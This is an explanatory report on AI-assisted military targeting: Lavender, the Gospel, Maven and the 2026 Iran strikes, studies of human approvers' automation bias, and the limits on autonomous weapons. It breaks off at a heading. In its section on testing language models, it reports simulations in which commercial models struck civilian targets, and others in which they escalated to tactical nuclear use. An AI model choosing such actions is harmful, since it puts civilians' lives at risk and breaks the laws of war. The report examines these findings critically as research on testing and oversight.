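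B. said the remaining human check on junior targets took about 20 seconds and consisted of confirming that the person was a man, usually from his voice. At that speed, one officer could check all 37,000 names in 206 hours. In the invented example, even if half the wrongly listed people were women and the check removed all of them, 21% of the remaining names would still be wrong. In practice the check would probably remove fewer errors, because most civilians who resemble fighters in the data are likely to be men.

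Other programs tracked the people on the list. One, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted staff when a marked man seemed to have entered his family home, where the air force could bomb him. It relied on his phone, which he might have lent to his son or brother. One source said he had added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had dropped.

Two sources said that in the first weeks the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. An officer could therefore rely on one number to decide who was a target and another to decide how many civilians could be killed with him.

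The officers' accounts do not fully agree. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, but others said Lavender's lists were approved about two weeks into the war and the largest expansion came some weeks after that. The reporter, Yuval Abraham, later said in +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* that, apart from the estimate of civilian deaths, checking for a man's voice was the only supervision for many months. So it is unclear how many of the 37,000 the air force attacked because of their scores.

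### The Gospel

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings as targets. IEMed (2025), a yearbook from the European Institute of the Mediterranean, lists it alongside Lavender and Fire Factory, an older system that helps plan air strikes and was first used in combat in 2021.

Some of the strongest evidence of the system's speed comes from the army's former chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) quotes him as saying that the army used to produce perhaps 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the system produced 100 a day in the 2021 war.

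In earlier wars the air force ran out of targets with military value after ten days to three weeks. This time the army reported attacking 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day in 2021. A shortage of targets used to limit bombing campaigns, whether or not anyone intended it to, and the new system removed that limit.

A source who worked in the army's target-production unit said that staff followed a checklist, had no time to look deeply into a target and expected their superiors to judge them by the number of targets they produced. Another source said that a person looked at each target before the attack but did not need to spend long on it.

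People had still chosen what to look for. By the army's count, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days were "power targets", a category that includes residential towers and public buildings. Several sources said the army hit these to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. The air force's chief of staff said all the attacks had a legitimate military target. If the sources are right, better software would only have found more such buildings.

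The target files also contained an estimate of how many civilians an attack would kill. A general order of "Collateral Damage 5" allowed staff to attack every target whose estimate was five or fewer. The American cut-off in Iraq determined who had to approve a strike, whereas this one, as the sources describe it, worked more like a filter on the list of targets. Raising it by one would have allowed attacks on another batch of homes.

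### The army's reply

The army answered in a statement that appears in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The IDF (2024) also published a longer account, which it last updated in October 2026. It says that both tools only help analysts to find and compare intelligence, and that neither can be the sole basis for choosing a target. The main disputed points are these:

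| What +972 Magazine's sources say | What the army says |
|---|---|
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people for possible attack | It is a database, and no such kill list exists |
| It rated how likely each person was to be a militant | The army has no AI that tries to predict this |
| Staff spent about 20 seconds on a junior target | An analyst must examine each target independently, and an intelligence officer must approve it |
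| The army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior militant | Commanders weigh each strike individually, never by category |
| About 10% of the names were wrong | The tools reduce errors (it gives no rate) |

The army's denial that any system predicts who is a terrorist is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 officer's talk. According to +972 Magazine, he told his audience, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He may have been describing a different program, but that would still mean the army had a system of the kind it says it does not use. He also said that people made the final decisions, which supports the army's broader position.

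The army and the officers could both be accurate about the human checks, because the army is mostly describing its rules and the officers are describing what they say they did in the first weeks of the war. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on an international law blog, notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the evidence suggests a preference for speed over accuracy, but that nobody can fully test the claims without access to the systems. Only the army has the records of how long each analyst spent on each file, which would settle much of the argument.

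### Maven and the war with Iran

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the XVIII Airborne Corps first tried it in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. By 2022, a team of 20 was using it to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war.

This comparison covers staff numbers but not mistakes, and it spans 19 years in which military computing improved in many other ways. Even so, few bureaucracies could do a job with a hundredth of the staff it once took. But 20 people may be less likely than 2,000 to include someone who happens to remember, as one officer did in 1999, that the target is on a different street.

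Maven has since spread through the US military. In March, Bloomberg reported that every regional command already used it and that the Pentagon planned to give it stable long-term funding (*Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). By September it had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026). In October the Marine Corps made it available to all its commands (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026).

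Its largest known test came when the United States began bombing Iran at the end of February 2026. US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). That is one every 86 seconds on average. Breaking Defense (2026) reports 13,000 targets in 38 days.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran the campaign as head of Central Command, said that humans would always decide what to shoot and when, and that with AI, work that once took hours or days could take seconds. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. According to Hvylya, The Washington Post reported that Maven also used Anthropic's language model Claude to suggest targets, supply their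 coordinates and rank them by importance.

The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credited a different model, xAI's Grok. In a sworn statement to a federal court, which Common Dreams quotes, he wrote that a government version of Grok within Maven had "enabled" US forces to hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Maven may well have run both models. "Enabled" could mean anything from summarising reports to picking out a building, and these accounts do not show how many targets a language model was the first to propose.

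It is also uncertain how much of the speed came from software. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls 1,000 targets in a day a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven. Cooper described the opening of the campaign as nearly double the scale of the assault on Iraq in 2003. The two comparisons may measure different things, but a force that managed about half as much in 2003 could already do more than a tenth as much before Maven. Planners had also probably prepared many of the first day's targets long before the war, since air bases and missile factories are fixed sites.

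Critics blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian deaths in Iran, where a strike on a school in Minab became the best-known case. Photographs of a damaged civilian building cannot show whether a person or a program first proposed it as a target. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, says in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that the critical distinction is between AI that supports targeting and AI that controls it. That distinction is clear at the moment of firing but much less clear earlier, when software selects which 1,000 of many thousands of possible targets a commander sees first.

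### Testing what language models choose

Researchers don't need access to secret systems to test how language models choose targets. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in three parts of the world with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. The models played rival countries and chose actions from a list over a series of turns. Drinkall counted how often they attacked civilian targets and dual-use targets, such as power stations that serve both civilians and armed forces. Each strike also had a simulated casualty value, modelled on the civilian casualty figures that militaries use.

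All three models attacked civilian targets, in breach of the duty of distinction. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, with an average casualty value of 28.4, and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90, with a casualty value of 17.6. The strikes became more harmful to civilians as a crisis went on, with the average casualty value across the simulations rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

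Drinkall concludes that a military choosing between models is also choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. The nearly fourfold gap between LLaMA and Gemini supports that. A buyer who tested only a model's first answer would miss the rise over time.

The experiment is weaker evidence about real operations. It tested ordinary commercial models playing whole governments, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. The study compares models only with one another, so it cannot show whether human officers with the same catalogue would have chosen fewer civilian targets. Developers have since released several generations of models, which could be better or worse.

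A later experiment gives little reason to assume that newer models are more restrained. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. Payne studied escalation between states, which is a different problem from deciding whether a shed contains a launcher. A military that wants to use a language model for decisions of that second kind needs to test the exact model and instructions it will use on that task, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes either.

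### Whether software can spare civilians

The first argument for letting software propose targets is that people do this work badly. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command during much of the war against Islamic State, told Task & Purpose that his forces collected more information than their analysts could process and often left a lot of it "on the floor". Some of that material may have shown where civilians were. In Kabul, the people watching the drone video were already convinced that the car held a bomb, and they all missed the child. A program that only looked for people near the target would not have been influenced by that belief and might have spotted the child.

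Software also lacks some human motives. B., who criticised much of what happened in Gaza, still said he had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. But people who were grieving and under pressure chose the cut-offs, and B. said that the machine's coldness "made it easier".

The Israeli military has used software to locate civilians as well as targets. In October 2023 it tracked more than a million mobile phones to estimate how many people had left each of 620 areas of Gaza. Officers told journalists that the map helped them decide what they could attack and with which weapons. Human Rights Watch objects that phone masts give only a rough location, and that power cuts and damage to the network made the locations even less accurate. A family whose phone had run out of battery would disappear from the map, so an attack on their street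 would seem to endanger fewer civilians than it did.

There is little measured evidence that software that proposes targets has saved lives. The IDF says its tools reduce the risk of errors but publishes no figures. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars with The Intercept, examined the early use of Maven in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased, with no evidence that the software had reduced it. The software may not have caused the increase. Project Maven began in 2017, the year President Trump loosened the rules for strikes outside recognised war zones, and the looser rules alone could have increased civilian harm.

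The effect of this software depends on how commanders use the time it saves. If it cuts the work on a target from two hours to ten minutes, they can spend the other 110 minutes checking the target or attack 12 times as many. In Gaza and Iran, the militaries used their systems to attack on a very large scale. If CSIS is right about a tenfold increase, civilian deaths per strike would have to fall by 90% to keep the number of civilians killed each day the same.

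A military could test whether its software helps by running it on old cases in which investigators later established who was in the building. It could give the same files to analysts who have not seen the software's answer, then compare how many wrong targets the software and the analysts proposed and how many civilians they overlooked. The cases would have to include strikes that nobody had complained about, because unnoticed mistakes are most likely there.

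## Checking that human approval is a real decision

When software proposes the targets, a person can approve an attack without deciding anything. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. An officer who clicks "approve" on every file can be named as the person responsible for the attack, but does nothing to protect the people in the building.

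### What a real approval needs

An approver needs enough time to examine the file and some evidence that did not come from the software, because the software's confidence score is not an independent check. They need to know what sort of mistakes the software makes, such as mistaking water tankers for fuel tankers. They also need to be free to refuse. If refusing requires a written explanation and approving takes one click, tired officers will approve more.

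A military can measure all of this, although each measurement can mislead.

| What the approver needs | What to measure | How the figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Seconds spent on each case | A quick check may follow days of earlier review |
| Independent evidence | Share of cases in which the approver opened a source the software had not used | Two sources may both go back to one report |
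| Knowledge of the software's errors | Share of planted errors the approver catches | Someone who rejects everything catches them all |
| Freedom to refuse | Share of recommendations rejected, and what happened to the people who rejected them | A low rate may mean the recommendations were good |

The rejection rate is the easiest measure to collect. Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. An officer who rejects only ten must have approved at least 90 wrong ones. But an officer who rejects 100 has not necessarily done better, because the rejected recommendations may have been correct.

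Supervisors can test whether approvers are making real decisions by mixing files they know to be wrong with the real ones and counting how many each approver rejects. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, using software that adds pictures of guns and bombs to X-rays of real bags. The planted files should copy mistakes that have killed people before, such as an address three years out of date, or two reports that both come from the same informant. The test also needs files on valid targets, to expose approvers who would score well just by rejecting most files. A military would have to run it on a copy of the system that cannot send orders to a weapon, since a missed error could otherwise kill someone. The test needs plenty of files because if an approver catches 40 errors out of 50, chance alone could move that 80% score by about 11 percentage points either way.

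Testing approvers with planted errors matters more as software improves. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more errors of this kind when a program was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a program's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, and its users now see mistakes so rarely that they catch only 30% of them, down from 80%. Wrong recommendations that still get approved fall only from 2% to 1.4% of all recommendations. The better program is still worth having, but it reduces wrong approvals by much less than the fall in its error rate suggests.

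### The time budget

US forces hit about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. One person approving them all in that day would have had 86 seconds for each, with no sleep or meals. At ten minutes each, the approvals would have taken 167 hours. That would have required 14 people, seven at a time, each reviewing about 72 files in a 12-hour shift without a break.

Adding a second approver for every target would raise the number of approvers to 28, far fewer than the 2,000 people who did targeting work in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A military that can attack 1,000 targets in a day can therefore assign enough people to give each one ten minutes of attention. Approvals become rushed when the rules reserve them for one or two senior officers, when commanders want more targets, or when a target is about to get away.

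Planners had probably reviewed many of those targets before the war. If 800 of the 1,000 needed only a two-minute check that nothing had changed, and the other 200 were new and needed ten minutes each, the work would take 60 hours, or 12 hours each for five people. A short final approval can be responsible in that case. It is hard to judge whether 86 seconds is enough, or the disputed figure of 20 seconds for junior targets on Israel's Lavender list, without knowing what review came before.

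Earlier reviews also go out of date, just as the databases that listed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade did. A two-minute check is useful if the approver looks at a recent picture of the site, but nearly useless if they only confirm that somebody approved it last year. The log should therefore record the age of the newest evidence as well as the time spent on the check.

More time doesn't guarantee a better decision either: the crews who misjudged Zemari Ahmadi's car in Kabul had about eight hours.

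### Following a machine's advice to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) looked for automation bias in a simulated drone campaign, first with 135 students and then with 423 online volunteers in the United States.

Each participant flew 12 missions. In each mission, eight aerial photographs appeared for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol that marked the people there as enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers had shown participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike to make them take the task seriously. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, but it could not analyse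 the pictures and disagreed with people at random half the time.

When the robot disagreed, the students changed their identification in 58% of cases, and their accuracy dropped from 72% to 54%. The online volunteers changed theirs in 67% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%, which is worse than chance. The robot disagreed on only half the missions, so the loss over the whole exercise was about half as large.

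These people had a reason to follow the robot. Someone who is unsure what they saw should follow an adviser who is right more often than they are, and the online volunteers rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Those who changed their answers had also been less confident to begin with. They mistakenly thought the robot was competent, and they couldn't learn otherwise because the experiment gave them no results. An officer who never hears whether past recommendations were right is in the same position.

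The experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so participants might have deferred to any second opinion. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, compared AI and human advisers. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, whether an aircraft was their own side's or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person did ten more, with seven or ten seconds to study a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds an adviser gave an opinion, right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in training.

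People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. AI advisers were more persuasive than human advisers when both were still in training, but less persuasive when both were well tested. With an AI adviser, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

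If that pattern holds in the military, a one-hour introduction to a targeting program could make officers trust it too much. But changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often right. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to listen to advice.

### Tests on cadets and soldiers

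Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Looking only at trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the researchers estimate rates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the civilians.

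The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to how well tested an adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had been through extensive testing and in 4.6% when it was still in training. For the civilians, the two rates were almost identical. This suggests that telling officers about a program's test results can affect how much they rely on it.

Both groups also appeared to show a lot of *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is reliable. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and civilians alike rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably too high. They count about as many trials as there would be if they had included every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Participants who gave the right answer and kept it would then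 be counted as rejecting the AI.

The experiment cannot show why the cadets did better. They had military training and lessons on AI, but West Point also selects its students. The civilians took part in 2022, when fewer people had used AI chatbots, and fewer than half of the invited cadets participated.

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross came closer to real working conditions. According to Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they built a detailed replica of a military targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky says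 the team found no automation bias, and that giving participants more detail removed the gap between the two sources. He also warns against relying too heavily on a single study.

This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically prefer a machine's recommendation to a person's. It is weaker evidence that they check the machine well, because an officer can trust software less than a colleague and still approve most of its mistakes. In the study, explanations led participants to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. But an explanation that makes people more willing to approve a strike helps only if the recommendation is right, so a military should also test its explanations on recommendations with planted errors.

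Image-recognition labels had even less influence in an Australian experiment. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, asked 81 officer cadets to imagine operating a remote-controlled gun to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The cadets watched short films and decided whether to shoot a person who came into view. Some films carried correct labels of the kind the software produces, some carried wrong ones and some had none. The labels made no significant difference to their decisions. The researchers suspected that the films were too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred them for a second round, and again found no significant effect. That round had only 27 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

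The cadets made serious mistakes on their own. In half the films, the person carried either a rifle or a camera. In the researchers' model, the chance of a correct decision about a person in military clothing was 94% with a rifle and 32% with a camera. In the blurred films, it was 87% and 20%. So the cadets usually shot the person with the camera, and correct labels did not significantly reduce this. The researchers think the camera's unusual shape caused these mistakes.

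### What officers say about trusting AI

Surveys also find that officers are cautious about trusting AI. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, now at the US Army War College, surveyed officers attending the Army and Naval War Colleges about hypothetical AI systems. He varied nine features, covering how the military would use a system, what it would achieve and who would oversee it (Modern War Institute, *Trust but verify*). The officers trusted AI more when it served non-lethal purposes, was more precise, left people some control and came under international oversight (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. Lushenko argues that these findings contradict earlier claims that service members defer to machines uncritically.

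What officers say about a hypothetical system may not match what they do with a real one. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that officers can approve such technologies without trusting them. Self-reports have a similar weakness. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of AI and human advisers in military moral decisions, participants often doubted the AI's moral understanding. None of those the AI advised mentioned following it blindly, but people who do so probably wouldn't describe it that way.

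### How far volunteers can stand in for trained crews

Holbrook's participants usually changed their minds when a robot disagreed at random, while the Australian cadets took little notice of labels. Training may explain part of the difference, but the participants also differed in what they could check. In Holbrook's experiment, the symbol had disappeared, so people had to rely on memory. The West Point cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, and the Australians could watch the person for themselves.

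The individual experiments are consistent with this. Holbrook's participants deferred to the robot more readily when they were less certain, and people in the nine-country survey changed their answers more often in the harder rounds. An officer who sees only coordinates, a label and a confidence score has no more to check than Holbrook's students had, and may defer as they did. Showing that officer the original video could help more than warning them about automation bias.

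Horowitz and Kahn argued that ordinary adults could stand in for military personnel because there was no reason to expect the two groups to identify aircraft differently. The West Point results count against this. The cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the matched civilians, and were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice. Holbrook and colleagues, by contrast, say that their task does not resemble real military procedures and call for tests on people with relevant expertise.

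Experiments with volunteers can show whether a tendency exists and what makes it stronger. The volunteers' error rates are a poor guide to those of a trained crew, and could be too high or too low. Crews have more skill, but they also work under conditions that these experiments left out. The volunteers had not already approved 70 files that day, or spent months with a program that was almost always right. They also had nothing to lose by refusing, unlike staff whose superiors judge them by how many targets they produce, so the experiments show very little about the freedom to refuse.

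### When the machine is right

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Members of the crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter, and some reported that it was descending towards the ship as if to attack. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded that the airliner was climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification signal. About seven minutes after take-off, the Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

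Kahn and colleagues cite this as a case of algorithm aversion, in which a crew under extreme stress rejected the machine's correct identification. It would be more accurate to say that the crew misread the machine's correct data. Altitude appeared as a number on small screens, and an operator had to compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. A clearer display might have saved the airliner, as might an alarm that sounded when someone reported a descent while the radar showed a climb.

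Waiting was also dangerous. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship in the Gulf, the USS Stark, with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. That attack made the captain's fear reasonable, but his crew had still misread the altitude.

People can also be wrong when all their information agrees. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. After 20 hours of fighting, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, the platoon's snipers reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks AI that flagged contradictions in the information might have changed the outcome, but he opposes letting a machine decide in close combat, where soldiers must work out what people intend.

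Software can help check human judgment, but trusting it by default would be as dangerous as dismissing it. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air defence missiles killed three people. The system's automated tracking and identification had failed, and its operators had followed a practice of relying on the automatic settings. When a crew's judgment differs from the system's output, it is usually safest to find out why before firing, if the threat allows time.

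### The Australian proposals

A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, imagines an officer who must decide at 2.47 in the morning whether to approve a target recommended by an ally's software. The software gives the target a confidence score of 0.94, and the ally's intelligence staff, whom the officer has never met, have studied it for 16 hours. The officer has 90 seconds to decide, including 30 for the legal officer's advice. According to the article, published Australian doctrine does not yet set a standard for this decision, so the officer has to invent a procedure on the spot. The article offers five procedures for units to try.

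In the first, the operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the name of the model and where its data came from. The commander acknowledges each item before authorising the strike. This would stop a commander from approving a mark on a map without knowing that a program put it there. The West Point results give some reason to think this information would affect officers' judgment.

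The confidence score is the weak point, because 0.94 sounds like a reason to fire. Even if the score is accurate, six in every 100 such recommendations are wrong, which would mean 60 wrong targets in a day of 1,000 strikes. The score may not be accurate in weather or terrain that the developers never tested, and it may not account for who else is in the building. The operator should also read out how often the program has been wrong in similar conditions and how old the newest picture is.

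The second procedure requires another officer's agreement when a partner country supplied the recommendation or when the expected civilian harm is above a set level. The second officer should review the file before hearing the first officer's answer, so that the two judgments are independent. The harm threshold has the same flaw as the American casualty cut-off, because nobody calls the second officer when staff wrongly estimate that a strike will harm no civilians. Sending a random sample of low-estimate strikes to a second officer would catch some of these errors.

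The third is a script of five questions for the legal officer, which the commander must acknowledge. The questions are whether the force can tell that the target is lawful without relying on the AI, whether the expected civilian harm is proportionate, where the data came from, whether Australian rules of engagement allow the strike, and what the lawyer would ask with ten more seconds. The first question is the most valuable part of the proposals because it forces somebody to look for independent evidence.

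In 30 seconds, the lawyer would have six seconds for each question and its answer. Nobody can judge proportionality in that time without having studied the target already. If reading out the details took another 15 seconds and consulting the second officer took 20, the commander would have only 25 of the 90 seconds left to look at the target. To keep the 90 seconds for the target itself, units should settle whatever they can at the start of the shift, including which country's rules apply, which version of the model is running and what its known faults are.

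The remaining two procedures mainly help with later attacks. Staff would flag recommendations based on doubtful data or a recently updated model. A flag would change what the unit had to record and when it had to review the attack, but it would not stop the strike. After striking an AI-recommended target, the unit would record the model, its confidence score and the evidence used to verify the target. These records would cover only strikes that went ahead. To produce the measurements in the table above, the unit would also have to log rejected recommendations and the time spent on every case, and test its approvers with planted errors.

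The Cove reminds readers that they can say no, but it does not say what should happen if the 90 seconds run out before somebody has answered every question. The rule should be to hold fire unless friendly forces are under attack, so that refusing doesn't take unusual courage. The Australian Army could test these procedures, including that rule, in an exercise. It could give them to half of its targeting teams, plant the same wrong targets in every team's list, and compare how many wrong targets each group approved and how many valid ones it lost.

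## Letting a weapon select and attack within set limits

An officer approves the use of an autonomous weapon system before anyone knows what it will attack or whether it will find a target, whereas an officer with 90 seconds to approve a target at least knows which target it is.

### What the commander approves

Suppose several rocket launchers like the one in the shed are firing on a brigade from farmland across a river, and enemy jamming cuts the radio links to the brigade's drones. The commander could send drones that search the farmland by themselves and attack any launcher their software recognises. Before take-off, the commander has to settle four things:

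1. the class of target, in this case truck-mounted rocket launchers
2. the area, say 10 square kilometres of fields
3. the period, perhaps two hours
4. the conditions, such as attacking only when the camera shows nobody else within 50 metres

The limits depend on one another. A rough description of a launcher may be enough on an empty plain, but not on a road that farmers use to bring in hay. The commander therefore needs to know what else is in the area, which takes much the same intelligence work as an ordinary strike. The commander gives up the last look at the target, when a person might notice that the tubes on the back of a truck are drainpipes.

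Forces have had such weapons for decades. Israel's Harpy drone, which Tan dates to the early 1990s, could find and destroy radar transmitters by itself. Military radars give off a distinctive signal, so restricting the weapon to them provides most of the protection for civilians. Protecting civilians is harder when the targets are trucks, because so many civilians drive them.

### How time and area multiply mistakes

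Invented figures can illustrate the risk the commander accepts. Civilian trucks that look like launchers from above appear at a rate of 0.5 per square kilometre per hour, and the software mistakes 2% of them for launchers.

*lookalikes encountered = 10 square kilometres × 2 hours × 0.5 = 10*

*expected wrongful attacks = 10 × 0.02 = 0.2*

On average, the brigade would wrongly attack one truck in every five missions. The figure changes quickly with the circumstances:

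| Change to the mission | Lookalikes encountered | Expected wrongful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.2 |
| Four hours instead of two | 20 | 0.4 |
| An area twice as long and twice as wide | 40 | 0.8 |
| Harvest time, with four times as many trucks | 40 | 0.8 |
| Fog, which raises the error rate to 10% | 10 | 1.0 |

The commander chooses when and where the drones can attack but can't control the harvest or the fog. Jamming has cut the radio links, so nobody can call the drones back if the weather changes. The drones would have to detect the fog themselves and stop.

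Whether the launchers are still there matters as much as the software's accuracy. If there are two in the area and the drones recognise 90% of launchers, they will make 1.8 correct attacks on average, and 10% of all their attacks will hit the wrong vehicle. If the launchers left the previous evening, every attack will hit the wrong vehicle. Once the drones have destroyed both launchers, another hour of searching adds an average of 0.1 wrongful attacks and no military benefit, so the mission should end then, even if the approved period has not run out.

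If each truck carries two people, these figures imply an expected toll of 0.4 deaths per mission, which is below a casualty threshold of even one. But 200 such missions would wrongly destroy about 40 trucks and kill about 80 people. An officer who approves missions one at a time would never see that total, so somebody more senior should set a limit for the whole campaign.

The 2% figure also has to be estimated through testing. If testers showed the software 50 lookalikes and it made no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 6%. An average can hide a local problem too. If the software nearly always misjudges one model of farm truck, and everyone in the valley drives that model, the test result won't predict how the software performs there.

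### Judging proportionality in advance

Lawyers and officers disagree about whether a commander can weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage for attacks that nobody has yet specified.

Supporters can point out that every proportionality judgment is a forecast. A commander who approves a bombing raid for the next morning does not know who will be walking past. With an autonomous weapon, the commander can set limits so tight that even the worst attack they allow would be proportionate. Suppose a weapon with a small warhead may attack only launchers that are firing on troops from open fields. Each launcher has roughly the same military value, and the explosion can harm only people close by. The commander can therefore weigh the worst case once, before take-off.

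One objection is that the value of a target changes. The first launcher may be delaying a river crossing, while the last may be retreating with no rockets left. Civilians move too, and a family might spend the night in a barn that was empty when the commander looked at the pictures. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, argues that only human reasoning can assess proportionality and that no current or emerging algorithm can. That is a reason not to let the drone judge proportionality, but it is a weaker objection to the supporters' case, in which a person makes that judgement beforehand.

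The limits have to work for each attack they allow, not just on average. Suppose staff expect ten attacks on rocket launchers to harm five civilians in total. That average of half a casualty per attack may seem acceptable for destroying a launcher. But if all five civilians are likely to be beside one launcher, parked next to a clinic, that attack could be excessive even if the other nine harm no civilians.

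A force also has a duty to cancel an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm excessive, but nobody can do this without a radio link to the drones. It would be a poor defence to say that nothing becomes apparent when nobody is watching, and that the law requires only what is feasible, because this would reward a force for not looking. It would be better to keep the search period short, since the commander's information gets older as the drones search.

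Judging an attack in advance is therefore easiest to defend when the targets are warships, radars or incoming missiles, which have a fairly stable military value and few civilians nearby. In a town, limits strict enough to cover the worst case might leave the weapon almost nothing it could lawfully attack.

### The American definitions

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). The White House ordered a revision in June 2026, but the Pentagon appears not to have issued one by early December.

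The directive classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon itself selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, and it still counts as autonomous if an operator supervises it and can override it.

A specific target group is a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft, not a type of tank. The drones over the farmland are autonomous because the commander has approved a class of target. If a scout had seen three launchers in an orchard and the commander had sent the drones to attack those three, the drones would probably be semi-autonomous.

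The boundary can shift during a mission. Tan imagines a swarm of drones on its way to attack a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

Some homing missiles are also hard to classify, because they lock on to a target only after launch. The directive treats these as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximise the chance that the missile's sensor will find only the targets they selected. The same missile could fit that description when fired at a lone warship but not when fired into a crowded strait.

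### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

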